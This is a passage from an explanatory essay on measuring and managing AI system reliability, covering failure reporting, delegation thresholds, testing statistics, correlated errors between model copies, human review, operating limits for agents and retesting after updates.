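Dai and colleagues propose a formal system in which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a bad experience, and an organisation looks for patterns in the reports and acts on them. They base the idea partly on American vaccine safety monitoring, in which patients and doctors report health problems after a vaccination and officials investigate any problem that appears more often than usual. A hospital could collect similar reports about software that writes up doctors' appointments, and might discover that it makes mistakes with drugs taken on a schedule. Dai and colleagues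 know of no such system in mainstream use for AI. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many products, which are little help in judging how any one of them behaves.

Even a good reporting system has no count of the tasks that went well. If people use a product n times for some kind of task, it fails at a rate f, and users report a share s of the failures, the expected number of reports is

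n × f × s.

A hundred failure reports could come from a million uses with a 1% failure rate, if users report 1% of failures, or from 10,000 uses with a 20% failure rate, if they report 5%. A failure map needs the failure rate, which cannot be calculated from the reports alone.

The company that runs a product usually knows n or can estimate it. Anthropic, for example, has a system called Clio that groups conversations with Claude by topic. The share of failures that users report is harder to find, because users can only report the failures they notice. The people in Zhou and Schellaert's second survey accepted many wrong answers, and a consultant with a persuasive but mistaken recommendation would have seen no reason to complain. Reports are therefore likely to miss the errors that do the most damage because nobody notices them. To find those errors, someone has to check a random sample of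 ordinary uses, including those nobody complained about.

Reports are better at detecting change. If the amount of use and people's readiness to complain stay about the same from one week to the next, a sudden rise in reports about one kind of task probably means the product has become worse at it. The GPT-4o update fits this description. A company can look for such a rise without knowing the failure rate before or after.

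## Deciding what a system can be trusted with

Complaints from users can reveal that a product has become worse at a task, but someone first has to decide whether to give it that task. Even an exact failure rate isn't enough to decide this, because a rate that is harmless when a system drafts emails may be ruinous when it pays suppliers.

### The delegation rule

Suppose that a success is worth B to the user and an error costs C, both compared with what would happen without delegation. If the system succeeds with probability p, delegating the task is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is greater than zero when

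p > C/(B + C).

In an invented example, a company wants a system to answer customers' billing questions. A correct answer saves 1 dollar of staff time and a wrong one costs 19 dollars to fix, so B = 1 and C = 19. The company should delegate only questions that the system answers correctly more than 19/20 = 95% of the time.

| Kind of question | Share of questions | Success rate | Average value in dollars |
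|---|---|---|---|
| About one invoice | 80% | 98% | 0.98 − 0.02 × 19 = +0.60 |
| About several invoices | 20% | 58% | 0.58 − 0.42 × 19 = −7.40 |
| All questions | 100% | 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 19 = −1.00 |

Delegating everything would lose 1 dollar per question. A manager who knew only the average of 90% would therefore be right to delegate nothing. A manager with a failure map could delegate just the questions about one invoice and gain 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48 dollars per incoming question.

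Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, argue that the accuracy a system needs depends on how it is used, not on the system itself. Users can lower the required accuracy by making errors cheaper. If staff could correct a wrong answer before the customer acted on it, so that it cost only 1 dollar, a success rate above 50% would be enough. Even answering the questions about several invoices would then gain an average of 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 dollars per question.

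### How much testing a claim needs

The company has to estimate these success rates from tests, and a short run of successes proves little. If a system fails on a share f of tasks, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

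Sixty trials without a failure indicate a failure rate below about 5%, which is just low enough for the billing questions. A claim of 99% reliability requires 300 trials without a failure.

A good system will often fail such a strict test. A system that is right 98% of the time has only a 30% chance of 60 successes in a row. Testers can allow some failures if they run more trials and fix both numbers in advance. At most five failures in 208 trials also supports a failure rate below 5%, and the same system would pass that test about three times in four.

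The bound holds only for tasks like those in the sample. Sixty questions from last year don't show how well the system handles a tariff that the company introduced this year. The trials also have to be independent. By the formula used for GSM-Symbolic, 50 variants of one problem whose results have a correlation of 0.5 give only about as much information as two separate problems.

A failure map needs trials for every kind of task, so requiring 60 trials without a failure for each of 50 kinds would take 3,000 trials. Some kinds would also pass by luck. A system that failed 5% of the time on every kind would still get through all 60 trials without a failure on about two or three of them.

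Testing alone can't establish that a system is safe enough for work where an error would be catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Trials would have to run for 3 billion hours without such an error to support a claim that a system meets this target. For such work, users have to limit the damage an error can do, for example by not letting a system make irreversible payments.

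### When copies of a model fail together

Asking several copies of a model and taking the most common answer raises the success rate only if the copies make different mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough estimates of quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers gave about as much information as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent ones.

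Copies of a more accurate model can be worse at checking each other than copies of a less accurate one. Beaumaster and Schrater had language models infer what their teammates in cooperative games were doing. GPT-5.4-mini misread a teammate 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11%. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all misread the same teammate 16% of the time, and three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 did so 9% of the time. If the copies' errors had been independent, these figures would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. When one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time for GPT-5.4-mini and about four-fifths of the time for Claude Opus 5.5.

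When two copies of a system make the same errors, their work can fail more often or less often than if their errors were independent. Suppose each copy is wrong 20% of the time. If the work fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared errors. If the work fails when either is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared errors.

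An organisation that runs many copies of a model also has to prepare for days when many of them fail at once. If 1,000 offices use the same model and each has a 1% chance of a failure on a given day, there would be about ten failures a day if they were independent. If the failures were fully shared, there would be none on most days and 1,000 on one day in a hundred.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and waiting cars added to the congestion. The company paused the service. Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi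 risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that some of the taxis blocked others, which is hard to sort out if the operator treats each car as independent.

### What to do with the unreliable tasks

The billing company can keep questions about several invoices away from the system, have a person review the answers, send those questions to another system, or let the system decline to answer. Review prevents only the errors that the reviewer catches. If that share is d, and staff then answer the question themselves, delegation with review is worth

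pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)C − the cost of the review.

| Choice for questions about several invoices | Value per question in dollars |
|---|---|
| Send the system's answers unchecked | −7.40 |
| Leave the questions to staff | 0 |
| Reviewer who catches 90% of errors | −0.22, minus the cost of the review |
| Reviewer who catches 98% of errors | +0.42, minus the cost of the review |
| Another system that is right 97% of the time | +0.40 |

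The system makes so many errors here that a reviewer would have to catch about 93% of them to break even, before counting the cost of the review. Catching 90% is therefore not enough. For questions about one invoice, a reviewer who catches 90% would add 0.9 × 0.02 × 19 = 0.34 dollars per question, so review is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

Catching a higher share of errors takes reviewers much more effort. In an illustrative model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), catching 90% of errors takes nine times as much effort as catching half. Reviewers also lose concentration when errors are rare. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks count human approval as real only if the records show reviewers taking their time and sometimes changing or rejecting what the system proposes. They also suggest inserting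 wrong but harmless proposals to measure how many the reviewers catch.

Routing depends on finding a system that succeeds where the first one fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above about 95%. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and choosing the right model for every question would have raised this to 96.7%. Chen trained several programs to make the choice, but they gained almost nothing over the best model. A language model given a summary of each model's strengths picked the best overall model every time.

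According to Chen, a question's wording gives little indication of which of the strongest models will answer it correctly. Routing is more promising when one system is clearly better at a recognisable kind of task, and a failure map can reveal such differences. Zhou and colleagues suggest using assessors to route or reject individual items.

The last option is to let the system decide when to decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. For t = 0.95 the penalty is 19, as in the billing example. But *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that stating penalties in the prompt had little effect on leading models. Training with a penalty for wrong answers and none for declining worked better.

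Another solution is to take the decision away from the model. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and weighed the payoffs in separate steps. A user could ask the model for an answer and its confidence, then have an ordinary program apply the threshold. This still depends on calibration, since a model that is 95% confident in everything will never decline.

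### When nobody can tell the tasks apart

All of these choices except reviewing everything require someone to recognise the unreliable tasks in advance. Suppose the billing company sorts its questions automatically, and the sorter passes a share a of the one-invoice questions to the system, along with a share e of the others by mistake. The gain per incoming question is

0.8 × a × 0.60 − 0.2 × e × 7.40 = 0.48a − 1.48e.

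These are the results if the sorter passes on 90% of the one-invoice questions:

| Several-invoice questions passed on by mistake | Gain per incoming question in dollars |
|---|---|
| 0% | +0.43 |
| 10% | +0.28 |
| 29% | 0.00 |
| 50% | −0.31 |
| 90% (the sorter can't tell them apart) | −0.90 |

Wrongly passing on a question about several invoices loses 7.40 dollars on average, while wrongly holding back a question about one invoice forgoes only 0.60 dollars. By the delegation rule, the sorter should pass on a question only if the chance that it concerns one invoice exceeds 7.40/(7.40 + 0.60) = 92.5%, and leave the rest to staff.

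Users sometimes have no warning that a system will fail at a task, just as the consultants in the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues had no obvious sign that GPT-4 would get the brand task wrong. If the company could not sort its questions at all, it would have only the 90% average to go on and should delegate none of them.

### Operating conditions for driverless cars and AI agents

Makers of driverless cars avoid part of this problem by limiting where and when a car may drive itself. They call these limits its *operational design domain*. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, covers the conditions the makers designed the system for, including weather, location, time of day and type of road. For example, a taxi service might drive only in one city and stop in heavy snow.

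A failure outside these conditions matters less, as long as the car does not drive there. Within them, an international safety standard cited by Riccio and Tonella requires developers to identify unsafe situations and either show that these are sufficiently implausible or take countermeasures.

Hsu and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents in banks. A bank would state how much an agent does without approval, in what setting it works, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. An agent for market research, for example, should refuse to handle margin calls (demands that an investor put up more money). The bank's claim fails if the agent carries on outside its stated setting. Failing any safety requirement also blocks the claim, however well the agent does on average.

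A car can check many of its operating conditions with a map, a clock or a sensor. But no instrument can distinguish the car-wash question from the coffee-shop question, and a company would probably describe both as advice about errands. Operating conditions for language models therefore have to be narrower than the categories people normally use for their work, and tests on neighbouring tasks can help set those conditions.

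The San Francisco power cut also shows that a list of operating conditions can be incomplete. Waymo had designed its cars to handle a dark traffic light, and its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, but the company had not prepared for so many confirmation requests at once. If agents need human help, their operating conditions should include how many may need it at once.

### How reliable agents have become

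A success rate also leaves out how an agent behaves from one run to the next and what happens when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton therefore measured four dimensions of reliability, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs |
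| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this does |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants, and the researchers used 165 of its tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. The agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions, and again with reworded instructions, changed formats and planted faults.

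Each task's score for consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks on every run therefore scores 1, while one that solves every task 60% of the time scores 0.04. With only five runs, chance raises low scores, so an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

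Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, but consistency of outcomes remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool faults well, but many still did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends on the choice of measures. Most models scored near the maximum for robustness to faults and changed formats, so those parts of the overall score had little room to rise. The lack of progress in consistency is stronger evidence of a gap, because consistency had plenty of room to improve. Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent program for each benchmark, and another might give different results. GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 of 92.4% on *Humanity's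 First Exam* also suggests that the newest models may be more consistent, at least on elementary questions.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but not safety. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of those three and causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs. The safety score is

1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations),

which is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99 for this agent. Including it would raise the average from 0.80 to about 0.85, so an agent that regularly causes catastrophes would look more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

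Even the separate score understates rare disasters. It weights low-, medium- and high-severity violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. The delegation rule doesn't cap how much an error can count. A company that uses the score should also set its own limit on how often each kind of serious violation may occur.

### How failure maps go out of date

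A failure map describes one version of a system with particular instructions and tools. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability expires when any of these changes, and that users should then retest whatever the change affects.

New models can be worse at tasks that older ones did well. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) tested several versions of Anthropic's Claude on programming requests and found that some later versions returned results in formats the request did not allow. With Claude Sonnet 4, a database function passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change by the provider may be the cause, but the trial was small, and ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure.

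Providers can change a service without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 online model services every hour for more than four months. Their method sends a model the letter "x" and tracks the probabilities it gives to the first token of its reply over time. They found nine likely changes across 14 services at one provider, Fireworks, or about two per service per year. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, compared with 332 dollars for a test with 100 algebra questions. The hourly check doesn't show which tasks have changed, but users can use it to decide when to run the more expensive test. The method works only with services that disclose these probabilities, and most don't.

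Repairs can also make a map of a system's competence misleading. Developers may fix the published failure but leave the underlying weakness, as with KataGo's rings. A user who retests only the published question would then wrongly mark the whole kind of task as safe.

Changes made by the company using a system can also make its map of the system's competence out of date. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompt template or the method of finding documents changes, and after any major change to the documents. Hsu and colleagues would also void a claim when an agent becomes able to take more consequential actions or loses an important control.

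### What retesting can detect

A retest is most informative if it asks the same questions before and after a change and compares the results one by one. Suppose a system's score on 1,000 questions falls from 90.0% to 88.5% after an update:

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the update | 860 | 40 |
| Wrong before the update | 25 | 75 |

Only the 65 questions whose result changed are evidence of whether the system got worse. If the update made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and 40 or more of the 65 would be changes for the worse only about 4% of the time. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, a drop this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

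Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this comparison, known as McNemar's test, in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check models that developers have compressed to run more cheaply. Detecting a drop of 0.3 percentage points takes about 30,000 questions if one result in ten changes. With only 100 questions on a single kind of task and ten changed results, at least nine must be for the worse, a net drop of 8 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A detailed failure map will therefore miss many smaller declines.

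Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change, since these add work but no evidence of a drop in performance. This makes sense for a compressed copy of the same model. It is riskier for a new model, which may fail on questions that the old one always got right.

A test of overall accuracy can also miss changes that cancel out. If an update corrects 30 answers to questions about single invoices but spoils 30 answers to questions that involve several, the average stays the same, but users who relied on the system for questions about several invoices are worse off. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring how often an update changes what a system does with a request, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. This reveals changes in both directions, but it misses a right answer that becomes wrong, because the system still answers both times.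 Testers therefore still have to mark the answers.

*RADE* also recommends a fresh set of unfamiliar questions alongside the fixed one, because the fixed set can show only whether the system has kept its known abilities. Fresh tests soon require a lot of marking. A company that updates its model every month and wants 60 new trials for each of 50 kinds of task has to mark 3,000 answers a month. It may do better to update less often or delegate fewer kinds of task.
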